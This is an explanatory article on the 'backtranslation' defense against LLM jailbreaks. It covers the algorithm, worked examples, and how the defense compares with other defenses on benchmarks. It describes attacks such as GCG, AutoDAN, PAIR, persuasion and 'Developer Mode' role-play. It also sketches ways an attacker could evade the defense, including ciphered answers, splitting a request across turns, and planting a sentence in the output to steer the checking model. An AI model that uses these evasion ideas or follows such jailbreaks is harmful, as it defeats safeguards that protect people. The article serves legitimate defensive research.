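# The backtranslation defense: inferring the prompt from a response to catch jailbreaks

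## Background: jailbreaks and the defenses that came before

The backtranslation defense is a method for protecting large language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed it in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, released in February and published that August in the Findings of ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. The model first drafts an answer, and a language model guesses what request that answer would fit. If the original model refuses the guessed request, the defense refuses the user's request too.

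### Why a model that refuses can still answer

Developers of chat models usually add safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This works fairly well on clean prompts, which state a harmful request plainly, but much less well on adversarial prompts, which put the same request in a form meant to get past the refusal. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the clean prompt asks for a plan to steal from a charity. The adversarial prompt recasts this as a role-play about a grand heist, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the plan.

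*SoK*, a 2025 survey of jailbreak defenses by Wang, Ji and colleagues, traces the standard explanation of why jailbreaks work to 2023 work by Alexander Wei and colleagues. First, safety training samples only some of the ways to phrase a request, so a prompt in a cipher or a rare language can fall outside the sample while the model still understands it. Second, the model has also learned to follow instructions and stay in character, and a prompt can make those habits conflict with its habit of refusing.

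On either account, the model can still refuse the plain version of the request, and the backtranslation defense relies on this. Wang and colleagues at UCLA assume that the target model refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly, and they warn that the method may not work on a model without safety training.

### The formal set-up, and who decides

Let M be the target model that needs protecting. An attacker starts from a clean prompt S₀ and applies an attack method A to produce the adversarial prompt S = A(S₀, M). The model's initial response is O = M(S). A judge J takes a request and an answer and returns 1 if the answer fulfils the request, and 0 otherwise. The attack succeeds when J(S₀, O) = 1.

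The judge compares the answer with S₀, which is what the attacker wanted, rather than with the disguised prompt S. If a model responds with a heist story that contains no usable plan, the answer would not count as a jailbreak.

A defense D wraps the model M to form a new system, D∘M. It succeeds on a given prompt when J(S₀, (D∘M)(S)) = 0, meaning that the defended system's answer no longer fulfils the clean prompt. This criterion doesn't specify how much the attacker knows. An attacker who can query the defended system can develop the prompt against the model and defense together, so that S = A(S₀, D∘M). This is called a defense-aware attack, and it tests the defense harder than an attack developed against the model alone.

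The defense success rate is the share of attack prompts that do not produce a harmful answer, or 100% minus the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues mostly measure it on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, so each request changes the rate by two percentage points. Even an undefended model has a defense success rate, because some attacks fail. In the UCLA tests, this baseline ranged from 4% to 94% depending on the attack and the model, so a defended model's score means little unless it is compared with the baseline.

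The success rates depend on how answers are judged. In most of the UCLA tests, GPT-4 rates each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. This is generous to the defense, because even an answer rated 9 counts as a success for it. For one attack, PAP, the researchers used a different GPT-4 judge with a scale from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 1 as a jailbreak. That standard is much stricter, so the PAP results should not be ranked with the others.

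The choice of judge can matter a lot, judging by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built a large benchmark of attacks and defenses called PandaGuard and ran several judges over the same answers. One judge, a simple rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, counted more attacks as successful than the language-model judges did, and its agreement with them was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The language-model judges agreed only moderately with one another. Defense success rates from papers that use different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

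### The attacks

Wang and colleagues tested against five kinds of attack:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's gradients to optimise a suffix, usually gibberish, that follows the harmful request.
- AutoDAN evolves readable adversarial prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has an attacker model rewrite the prompt repeatedly in light of the target's replies.
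- PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) rephrases the request using techniques of human persuasion.
- Fixed role-play templates, such as one called AIM, attach a ready-made persona to any request.

Researchers still use several of these attacks. *TERM*, a defense paper from November 2026, includes GCG, AutoDAN and AIM among its seven attack families. The attacks differ in the access they need. GCG requires gradients and AutoDAN requires the model's output probabilities, both of which are hard to define for a defended system that chains several model calls. PAIR needs only the system's replies, and it is the only attack that Wang and colleagues ran against the model and defense together.

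### What earlier defenses did

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, divides defenses into those that process the prompt before it reaches the target model and those that process the model's response. Most of the defenses that Wang and colleagues discuss process the prompt.

A perplexity filter is the simplest. Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

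PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(token | the tokens before it) ),

and the filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. This suits GCG, whose suffixes look like noise. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000. The filter has little to catch in a persuasive paragraph or a role-play, because both read as ordinary prose.

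Paraphrasing defenses have another model reword every prompt, in the hope that this destroys whatever made the attack work. Gibberish tends not to survive the rewording, but a story can. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase the heist prompt, it returned the same role-play in more polished language, and the target model again wrote the plan.

SmoothLLM exploits the fact that optimised suffixes are brittle. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, collects an answer to every copy and refuses if most of the copies draw a refusal. The UCLA tests used three copies with a tenth of the characters altered. Suppose each altered copy independently fails as a jailbreak with probability α. The chance that at least two of the three fail is

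α³ + 3α²(1 − α).

If α is 0.9, as it might be for a fragile suffix, the vote raises the defense's chance of success to about 97%. If α is 0.2, the vote lowers it to about 10%. So voting helps only when random typos already break the attack most of the time, and a fluent request can usually still be understood with some typos. Wang, Ji and colleagues class SmoothLLM as a response-side method because the vote depends on the answers, but it changes the prompt.

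Operators can also add to the prompt one or two sample exchanges in which an assistant handles a harmful request safely, and the model tends to follow the pattern. This takes little extra compute and no extra model call. But the attacker's text stays in the context unaltered, so the examples have to influence the model more than that text does.

Pratap and colleagues audited six defenses, most of them on the input side, and found that the defenses' assumptions fail on fluent attacks whose harmful content lies in their meaning. One reason to expect this is that the attacker writes the prompt and can rewrite it until it no longer has whatever property a defense looks for.

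LLM Self Defense, which Mansi Phute and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks the model's answer by asking a language model whether it is harmful. Wang and colleagues built their own version, called response check, for comparison. In response check, the target model rates the harmfulness of its own answer from 1 to 10, and the system refuses if the rating is above a set threshold. Two of their three target models, Meta's Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B (an open model derived from Llama 2), judged most harmless exchanges to be unethical or illegal.

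That failure helps explain the design of the backtranslation defense. Safety training mainly teaches a model to decline requests, which is a different task from rating harm on a scale. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep working from the response while asking the target model only to accept or refuse a request, as it already does. They argue that the response is harder for an attacker to manipulate than the prompt, because the attacker writes the prompt directly but can influence the response only through the model.

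### What "backtranslation" means here

The defense takes its name from machine translation, where back-translation has a different meaning. There it means automatically translating text from the target language into the source language. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) used it to get more training data. Someone building an English-to-German system has plenty of German news text with no English counterpart. They can translate that text with a German-to-English system and add the resulting pairs to the training set. In each pair, the English is a machine's reconstruction of what might have produced the genuine German text.

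Inspired by the machine-translation method, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the same logic to instructions in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. Their model, built at Meta, reads a passage from the web and predicts an instruction that the passage would correctly answer, which gives a pair for training. Many of the predicted instructions were poor, and training on all the pairs did not improve the model's ability to follow instructions, so they had the model score the pairs and kept only the best.

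This is the work most similar to the UCLA defense, although Wang and colleagues cite neither paper. They also infer the request behind an answer and discard guesses that fit badly, but they use the guess to check a user's prompt, not to train a model. Their method involves no translation between languages.

A separate jailbreak defense from the same month does use translation. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) translate the user's prompt through three non-Indo-European languages and back into English before passing it to the target model. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common terms, which makes a veiled request easier to recognise. On Vicuna, this cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 26%. Because the defense works on the prompt, it also alters harmless ones. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500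 school mathematics problems in their original wording, but 357 after translation. Confusingly, Yung and colleagues call the final translation into English "backtranslating".

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses "Back-Translation" in the translation sense, as a baseline defense against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training. This baseline, credited to a different group, translates the prompt from English to Chinese and back. Its weak results have no bearing on the UCLA method.

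In the appendix to their PandaGuard benchmark paper, Shen and colleagues list "BackTranslation" among the defenses that transform the input, state that it "translates content across languages to neutralize attacks", and cite the UCLA paper for it. That description is wrong. *Prefix Probing* (2025), a paper on detecting harmful content, correctly classes the method as a response-based defense in which the model reconstructs a possible input from its own response.

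PandaGuard's software does not contain the error in the appendix's description. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.back_translate* names the four UCLA authors, prompts a language model to guess the user's request from the response, and contains no translation between languages. If the benchmark ran this code, its scores for "BackTranslation" are evidence about the UCLA method.

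## How the defense works, step by step

The defended system answers the user's prompt S as usual, but holds the answer back until it has run some checks. These need a second role besides the target model M: a backtranslation model B, which guesses requests from answers. Wang and colleagues give the procedure as a short algorithm:

1. M answers the prompt, which gives the initial response O = M(S).
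2. If O is already a refusal, the system returns a fixed refusal text and stops.
3. Otherwise B reads O and guesses the request behind it, which gives the inferred prompt S' = B(O).
4. A likelihood filter checks whether O would be a plausible answer to S'. If it wouldn't, the system drops the guess and returns O.
5. M answers the inferred prompt, which gives a second response O' = M(S').
6. If O' is a refusal, the system returns the fixed refusal text. Otherwise it returns O unchanged.

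Returning O rather than O' keeps answers to harmless prompts useful, because B's guess usually leaves out details. If someone asks for an egg-free lemon cake for twelve people, B might guess only "Create a cake recipe", and an answer to that would be of little use to them. The system uses O' only to check whether M refuses.

Wang and colleagues use the same text for every refusal so that it gives attackers no useful information. A model's refusal often explains what was wrong with the request, and PAIR could use that explanation to revise the prompt. The system replaces even the refusals that M produces at step 2, so the wording doesn't show which check stopped the prompt. The delay might still reveal this, since a refusal at step 2 takes one model call and a refusal at step 6 takes three. PandaGuard's version has an optional setting, off by default, that gives up this protection by returning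 O' in place of O or the fixed text.

### The instruction to the backtranslation model

Wang and colleagues use an off-the-shelf language model as B, though they mention that one could train a model for the role. They give the model the response and ask it to guess the user's request. If several requests are possible, they instruct it to "give the most harmful one".

A harmful answer often fits innocent requests too. For example, a plan for a theft could be a reply to a thief or to a thriller writer. If a thief asked for the plan but B guessed the writer's request, M would probably accept that request, and the system would release the plan. Asking B for the most harmful candidate makes this mistake less likely, but B will then sometimes infer a harmful request when the answer was for a writer.

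*Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) contains a more neutral instruction for a similar task. It asks an "intention analyzer" to propose, "without judgment", three prompts that could have produced the output. One sample output lists tools for cutting down a stop sign, which either a vandal or a road crew might want. A later stage weighs the three guesses. The backtranslation defense tests only one guess, so its instruction has to determine which reading to test.

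### The heist example

The PAIR attack in the previous section turned a request for a plan to steal from a charity into a role-play and sent it to GPT-3.5-turbo. The model's initial response O was a plan with an objective, a time frame and a reconnaissance phase. Because O was not a refusal, the system passed it to B, which inferred the prompt S', "Steal from a high-value target." The UCLA team ran the likelihood filter only on open models, so the system did not use it here. Given S', GPT-3.5-turbo replied that it could not help with illegal activities, including stealing. The system therefore discarded the plan and sent the user the fixed text, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request."

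The inferred prompt, S', leaves out the charity in the attacker's original request, because the role-play replaced it with a placeholder and the answer copied the placeholder. But S' doesn't have to match the original. It only has to be harmful and plain enough for M to refuse, and it no longer contains the persona and story that got the request past M.

### Why the guess should be easier to refuse

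Wang and colleagues expect S' to lack whatever wording got past M's training, since the attacker didn't write S'. M then only has to refuse a prompt without that wording.

Bayes' rule suggests why the guess tends to come out clean, although Wang and colleagues don't put it this way. The probability that a request S' lies behind an answer O is

P(S' | O) ∝ P(O | S') · P(S').

The last factor is how common the request is. A page of role-play or a string of gibberish can produce a theft plan, but very few people write such prompts, so a model that sees only the plan will usually infer a short, ordinary request. The "most harmful" instruction then influences which of the ordinary requests that fit the plan it chooses.

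For the defense to stop a jailbreak in this way, the answer has to reveal what the attacker wanted, B has to recover it, and M has to refuse it. Leaving the filter aside, the chance of this is

P(O reveals the intent) × P(B recovers it, given that O reveals it) × P(M refuses S', given that B recovered it).

If each of these were 95%, the defense would stop about 86% of the jailbreaks that reach it. The filter can lower this rate further by discarding a good guess. A failure at any of these points causes the system to release O.

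### When the answer hides the intent

Some evidence suggests that a harmful answer usually reveals the attacker's intent. In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a different defense, SENTINEL, on the same premise. It compares short stretches of the prompt with those of the answer, keeps the parts that match in meaning, and measures how strongly those parts activate the model's internal signal for refusal.

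They then attacked SENTINEL on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, with full access to the model, and tried to make the matching pick out the wrong words. When the attack only forced a compliant opening sentence, the matching failed, but the answers often drifted off topic or turned into gibberish. Adding the harmful request to the forced opening kept the answers on topic, but the matching then found the intent almost perfectly. The attacks succeeded 3% to 7% of the time across both versions. This supports the idea that an attacker struggles to hide the intent and still get the harmful answer. But SENTINEL also reads the prompt, unlike B, and neither version of the attack asked the model to put its answer into code.

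Encoded answers are a more likely weakness. If the prompt asks for a reply in a cipher and M can write one, B receives scrambled text and may be unable to infer the prompt from it. The attacker can still decode the reply.

A more capable B might also decode it, but that may not be enough. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem on the input side, where a vision-language model restates an encoded prompt in plain words before a safety classifier screens it. Classifiers blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests written as code-completion tasks. When the model first restated those tasks in plain language, the block rate fell to between 18% and 27%, because the restatement lost what the classifiers had been reacting to. The figures don't carry over directly to the backtranslation defense, which relies on a chat model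 refusing a guessed prompt, but they show that a plain restatement can be easy to read and still leave out the harm.

Some harmful answers need no code, because they look like replies to an innocent question. A paragraph on how two household chemicals react could answer a question about cleaning safely, and B can't infer a malicious purpose that left no trace in the text. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a task across several harmless-looking turns. *One Turn Too Late* deals with this kind of attack, and its proposed defense looks for the turn at which the next answer would make the whole conversation sufficient for harmful action. The backtranslation algorithm takes one prompt and one answer and keeps no record of earlier turns. PandaGuard's version passes on only the last message of a conversation.

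The attacker also has more influence over O than the argument suggests. The heist prompt specified how the reply should begin, and GPT-3.5-turbo began it that way. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a gibberish suffix from GCG started with the word "Website". Vicuna's answer then described stealing from a charity's website, and B's guess mentioned the website too, so a word from the attack reached the inferred prompt. Vicuna still refused that prompt, so the word did no harm. But an attacker who knows about the defense could ask M to surround the harmful part with innocent material, or to include a sentence telling B which request to report. B reads O as part of its own prompt, so such a sentence might work.

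### When the guess misses

B can be a weaker model than M, because its guess never reaches the user. To see how much the choice matters, Wang and colleagues kept Vicuna-13B as the target and tried three backtranslation models against attacks developed on the undefended target. The defense success rates with each model in the role of B were:

| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo as B | Llama-2-13B as B | Vicuna-13B as B |
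| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| PAIR | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 96% | 92% |

They conclude that the choice has little effect, which seems right for these three models. The last figure is 92% here but 96% in the paper's main results, although the models and the attack are the same. That gap is two requests out of 50, and the largest gap in the table is three. With so few requests, a rate near 95% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The table therefore can't rank the models, and GPT-3.5-turbo's slightly lower scores may be due to chance. All three models were also of roughly the same generation, and the test doesn't show how small B could be before its guesses got worse.

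A safety-trained B might also decline to write down a harmful request, which could weaken the defense. In PandaGuard's code, a reply from B that contains no colon becomes an empty inferred prompt. If the filter accepts this empty prompt, M receives a blank message and probably responds with something harmless, so the system releases O.

### When the model accepts the plain request

The defense can catch a harmful request only if M would refuse the clean version of it, which is why M is assumed to have had safety training.

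The training need not be especially strong. Vicuna's developers did not particularly optimise it for safety, yet the defense scored at least 92% in every cell of the table above where Vicuna was the target. AdvBench consists of blatant requests, though, such as the one about robbing a charity. The defense adds much less for borderline requests that M might accept when asked directly, because it can at best restore the judgement M would have made on a clean prompt.

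### How the system recognises a refusal

Steps 2 and 6 both depend on telling a refusal from an answer. Wang and colleagues count a response as a refusal if any of 28 strings appears anywhere in it, using a list based on one from the work that introduced GCG. Most of the strings are stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", but the list also includes "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". The search also matches parts of words, so a response containing "I'm anxious" counts as a refusal because "I'm an" is on the list.

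At step 2, a false match blocks an answer before B runs. If someone asks about parking rules and the model's answer contains "illegal", they would receive the fixed refusal instead. The word search would also block a harmful answer that opens with a warning that the act is illegal. That counts as a success for the defense even though it never inferred a prompt, so the word search may account for part of the measured success rates.

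A missed refusal at step 6 is more serious. The published list includes "I can't assist" and "I can't provide" but not "I can't help", so "I can't help with that" matches nothing on it. If GPT-3.5-turbo had refused the heist guess in those words, the system would have classified the refusal as acceptance and returned the plan. If the code compares characters exactly, it would also miss "I’m sorry, but I can’t do that" with curly apostrophes. The list suits models from 2023, and anyone using the defense with a newer model would have to check how that model refuses.

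PandaGuard uses a much shorter list. Its code checks O for "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and checks O' for those phrases plus "I do not have the information". This avoids the false matches on "illegal" and "OpenAI", but it misses more refusals, including "I can't assist". PandaGuard also computes the likelihood filter with B, whereas the paper uses M. Its scores therefore measure a variant of the UCLA defense.

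A trained classifier is the obvious replacement for the list. Protect AI's *No Refusal Scanner*, a tool that detects refusals in model output, uses one and offers simple rules as a lighter option. A classifier could recognise wordings that no list includes, but it would not resolve every case. If a model is asked to "Steal from a high-value target", it might give advice on protecting valuables, which neither refuses nor complies. Under the algorithm that is not a refusal, so the user would still get the heist plan.

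### Later methods that infer intent

*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), released a month after the UCLA paper and citing it, also infers the prompt from the response. However, it uses language-model agents to judge the response instead of testing whether the target model refuses the inferred prompt. One agent analyses the intention behind the response, another infers possible original prompts, and a third judges whether the response is acceptable. None of the agents sees the user's prompt, because it might contain text that would mislead them too.

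That makes the choice of defending model matter far more. With GPT-3.5 as the target, the three-agent system let through between 3% and 26% of attacks, depending on which model played the agents, compared with 56% with no defense. Vicuna-13B was the worst of the nine models tested, but in the UCLA tests it did about as well as any other as the backtranslation model. This may be because the weaker model has to judge in AutoDefense but only has to guess the prompt in the UCLA method, although the two sets of tests also used different attacks and targets.

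Zeng and colleagues also gave the inferred prompts to Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because it worked better in their tests when it was given a prompt along with the response. Adding Llama Guard to a system built on Llama-2-7B cut wrongful refusals from 37% to 7%, but the share of successful attacks rose from 3% to 11%.

*SAID* (2025) keeps the refusal test but draws its guess from the user's prompt instead of the model's response. The target model extracts the core intents from the prompt, then answers each one with a safety prefix attached. The system rejects the prompt if any of these answers is a refusal. This can work without a full initial response, but the target model has to read the attacker's text to extract the intents.

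Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) address attacks that unfold over several turns in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances*. They infer the intention both forward from the request and backward from the response. Using the request could help when the response looks innocent on its own, but it also exposes the defense to the manipulation that reading only the response was meant to avoid.

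## How many attacks it stops

Wang and colleagues ran the first tests in 2024, on 50 AdvBench requests and three target models from 2023, with Vicuna-13B as the backtranslation model. Their lenient GPT-4 judge scored every attack except PAP, which had the stricter judge. These are the defense success rates against attacks that took no account of the defense:

| Attack | Target | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Response check | In-context examples | Backtranslation |
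| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | Llama-2 | 66% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | Vicuna | 8% | 92% | 84% | 30% | 64% | 98% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 70% | 78% | 66% | 98% | 88% |
| PAIR | Llama-2 | 64% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8% | 76% | 80% | 32% | 70% | 94% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 64% | 72% | 96% | 68% | 98% |
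| AutoDAN | Llama-2 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 4% | 24% | 30% | 12% | 22% | 96% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 20% | 38% | 30% | 90% | 70% |

The GCG rows show little difference between backtranslation and the prompt-side defenses, because SmoothLLM and paraphrasing already stop most gibberish suffixes. On GPT-3.5, only three of the 50 requests got through even without a defense. Wang and colleagues had no access to that model's gradients, so they reused suffixes optimised on other models.

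Backtranslation's advantage is clearest on fluent attacks, especially AutoDAN against Vicuna. In one example, AutoDAN's prompt uses several hundred words to tell Vicuna to play an unrestricted "Developer Mode" version of itself. Adding typos or rewording the prompt didn't remove the role-play, and Vicuna still wrote a post encouraging drunk driving. Backtranslation also stopped more than 90% of attacks on Vicuna from each of ten fixed templates. On one of those templates, called John, SmoothLLM and paraphrasing did worse than no defense.

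Wang and colleagues reported the results in the in-context column only in an appendix, because they said the method was a different kind of defense and could be combined with theirs. Adding a single sample exchange to the prompt beat backtranslation on GPT-3.5 against both PAIR (98% to 88%) and PAP (90% to 70%). It did much worse than backtranslation on Vicuna, so neither method was best everywhere. The 19% for AutoDAN on Llama-2 is probably a misprint, since 50 requests can only give even percentages.

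### What 50 requests can show

Against PAIR attacks on GPT-3.5, backtranslation outperforms paraphrasing by ten percentage points, or five requests. Their 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) overlap, running from about 76% to 94% for backtranslation and from about 65% to 87% for paraphrasing.

Both defenses faced the same attack prompts, so a paired comparison could detect a difference even though the intervals overlap. That requires request-by-request results, which Wang and colleagues did not publish. In the best case for backtranslation, it stopped every attack that paraphrasing stopped, plus five more. An exact sign test on those five gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, which is still above the usual 0.05 threshold. But chance can't explain the AutoDAN result on Vicuna, where backtranslation stopped 48 attacks and paraphrasing stopped 15.

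The choice of judge adds uncertainty that the confidence intervals don't include. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) ran eight attacks on three undefended models, using a 50-request AdvBench subset chosen in the same way. They measured an average attack success rate of 68.3% by searching for refusal phrases, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with a language model following a scoring guide. For AutoDAN on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, the three methods gave 100%, 4% and 64%. A different judge could therefore change the 2024 figures by far more than the gaps between some of the defenses.

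Nguyen and colleagues also put each plain request to Llama-2-7B 100 times, at a common randomness setting. For half of the requests, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer among the 100. The backtranslation defense assumes that the target model refuses plain requests, but this result suggests that refusal is partly random. If the defended system samples its answers, a user who resubmits a prompt gets a new initial response, a new guess at the prompt, and a new decision about whether to refuse that guess. If the defense had an independent 95% chance of stopping each try, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tries would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real failures probably cluster on particular requests, so the risk would grow more slowly than this.

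### When the attacker can query the defense

In the defense-aware test, PAIR ran 20 parallel conversations of up to three rounds for each request, with Vicuna-13B writing the prompts. Backtranslation's success rate was lower than in the ordinary PAIR test, falling from 88% to 76% on GPT-3.5, from 98% to 94% on Llama-2 and from 94% to 56% on Vicuna.

The fall on Vicuna is 19 of the 50 requests. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to Vicuna's weak safety training. That fits how the defense works, because the attacker needs an answer whose inferred prompt the target will accept, and a model that refuses less often accepts more of these prompts. The other defenses did far worse on Vicuna, with none above 12%. On GPT-3.5, in-context examples did slightly better than backtranslation, at 80%.

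These results show better than the earlier table how the defense would perform against a determined attacker, but they come from a single attack that used a fairly weak model. Wang and colleagues list the lack of tests with defense-aware versions of GCG and AutoDAN as a limitation. Later research on other defenses found that testing against a fixed set of attacks overstates how robust a defense is.

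### A larger independent test

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested backtranslation on newer models and about ten times as many requests. They applied seven attacks to all 520 AdvBench requests and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. The targets were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. They started from the UCLA code and had each target model do its own backtranslation. They also tested LLM Self Defense, listed in the table as self-evaluation.

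| Attack | Qwen: none | Qwen: backtranslation | Qwen: self-evaluation | Mistral: none | Mistral: backtranslation | Mistral: self-evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 14.0% | 95.0% | 80.6% | 11.5% | 77.7% | 94.8% |
| IFSJ | 93.8% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 3.3% | 76.7% | 90.8% |
| PAIR | 49.0% | 88.7% | 85.8% | 32.9% | 83.8% | 96.5% |
| REDA | 7.1% | 86.5% | 100% | 7.1% | 82.7% | 100% |
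| ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 0.8% | 71.2% | 84.0% |
| DRA | 5.6% | 66.9% | 41.3% | 15.6% | 59.4% | 93.7% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 15.2% | 73.8% | 95.4% |
| Average | 31.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 12.3% | 75.1% | 93.6% |

The defense clearly works on these models too. It stopped far more attacks than SmoothLLM, which stopped an average of 44.2% on Qwen and 26.2% on Mistral. But backtranslation still let through about one in seven attacks on Qwen and one in four on Mistral, and none of the seven attack methods was designed to get around the defense.

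DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it, was the most successful attack against backtranslation on both models. With no defense, Qwen gave safe responses to 99.6% of the plain AdvBench requests, so weak safety training can't be the main reason backtranslation failed on that model. The failures must come mostly from other steps, such as a guess at the prompt that missed the harm, a likelihood filter that discarded a good guess, or a refusal that the code didn't detect. Zhao and colleagues did not break the results down by step.

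Without a defense, Mistral responded safely to only 44.4% of plain AdvBench requests, so the method's main assumption, that the model refuses harmful requests when they are stated plainly, fails for more than half of them. Yet backtranslation raised the rate on the same requests to 91.3%. If it had only restored the model's judgement of the plain request, the rate would have changed little.

There are at least two possible explanations. The instruction to guess the most harmful request may produce a blunter prompt than the original, which Mistral then refuses. Or the refusal-string list may count some harmful answers as refusals. Zhao and colleagues observed that models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer, and a warning that contains "illegal" would match the list. Rerunning the test with a better refusal detector would help distinguish the two explanations.

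### Uneven results on newer models

Zhao and colleagues also tested five models on MaliciousInstruct, a separate set of 100 harmful requests. Each cell gives the defense success rate without a defense and then with backtranslation:

| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo | DRA | ReNeLLM | REDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 89% | 2% → 50% | 9% → 80% | 14% → 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 19% → 80% | 10% → 56% | 9% → 78% | 13% → 81% |
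| Qwen3-8B | 40% → 86% | 8% → 25% | 15% → 78% | 13% → 83% |
| GLM-4-9B | 13% → 80% | 18% → 51% | 28% → 43% | 18% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% → 85% | 8% → 21% | 44% → 53% | 29% → 35% |

The defense added only 6 to 17 points on Llama-3.1-8B, although Meta had given that model safety training. It also added just 15 points against ReNeLLM and REDA on GLM-4, a Chinese open model.

One possible cause is that the code missed Llama's refusals, but nobody has tested this. *Prefix Probing* provides some indirect support. Its detection method searches for the opening words that best separate a model's responses to harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal openings it found included "I can't" for Llama-3.1-8B and "I can't help" for the 70-billion-parameter version. The UCLA list contains neither phrase, though it includes two longer ones that start with "I can't".

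*Prefix Probing* also tested backtranslation as a detector of harmful prompts, on eight open models with up to 72 billion parameters. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Backtranslation's average F1 ranged from 45.7 on Qwen2.5-72B to 78.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that gained least in Zhao and colleagues' test. Llama could have done well here and poorly there if its guesses are good and the refusal check is the weak step, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to establish this.

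The F1 scores also don't measure how often the defense stops attacks. Only one of the five datasets targets jailbreaks, and the labels describe the prompt, not the response. If a model responds harmlessly to a harmful prompt, backtranslation may rightly release the response, but this counts as a miss in the F1 score. Even so, the low score for Qwen2.5-72B suggests that a larger model doesn't necessarily make the method work better.

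PandaBench, Shen and colleagues' benchmark, covers 49 models, including commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Shen and colleagues plot the results for each defense but don't state a number for backtranslation. They report that all the defenses lowered attack success and that paraphrasing and a meaning-preserving variant of SmoothLLM were especially robust. In the 2024 tests, by contrast, paraphrasing usually did worse than backtranslation, though PandaGuard runs a modified version of UCLA's backtranslation method.

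Attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against undefended GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, compared with more than 20% for DeepSeek-R1. Any defense would therefore have few successful attacks to stop on the first two models. These rates are averages over a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show how often someone who kept adapting the prompt would succeed.

### Refusing a request or rating an answer

Wang and colleagues' results on Vicuna seem to support their claim that a model refuses harmful requests better than it rates its own answers. Response check, which has the model rate its own answer, stopped 30% of GCG, 32% of PAIR and 12% of AutoDAN attacks, while backtranslation stopped at least 94% of each type.

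However, response check refused on Vicuna and Llama-2 only when the model gave its answer the maximum rating of 10, while on GPT-3.5 a rating of 5 was enough. The higher threshold was meant to limit false alarms, but it also made the check easier to pass. Even so, response check matched or beat backtranslation on Llama-2 against GCG and AutoDAN.

In the 2026 results, self-evaluation beat backtranslation against every attack on Mistral, averaging 93.6% to backtranslation's 75.1%. On Qwen, self-evaluation averaged 80.1% and backtranslation 85.5%, with most of the gap due to DRA. Without DRA, the averages would be about 87% and 89%.

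Mistral's result makes sense if a model can recognise harm that it doesn't refuse to produce. Backtranslation depends on refusal, which is weak in Mistral, while self-evaluation asks the model about harm directly. *Prefix Probing* supports this explanation. It asked each of the eight models whether a prompt was harmful, and the average F1 was between 82.9 and 86.7, higher than backtranslation's on every model. In a separate check, about 5% of harmful prompts drew a harmful answer from a model that had correctly identified the prompt as harmful. The 2024 claim therefore doesn't hold in general, and looks like a finding about particular models and one self-rating instruction.

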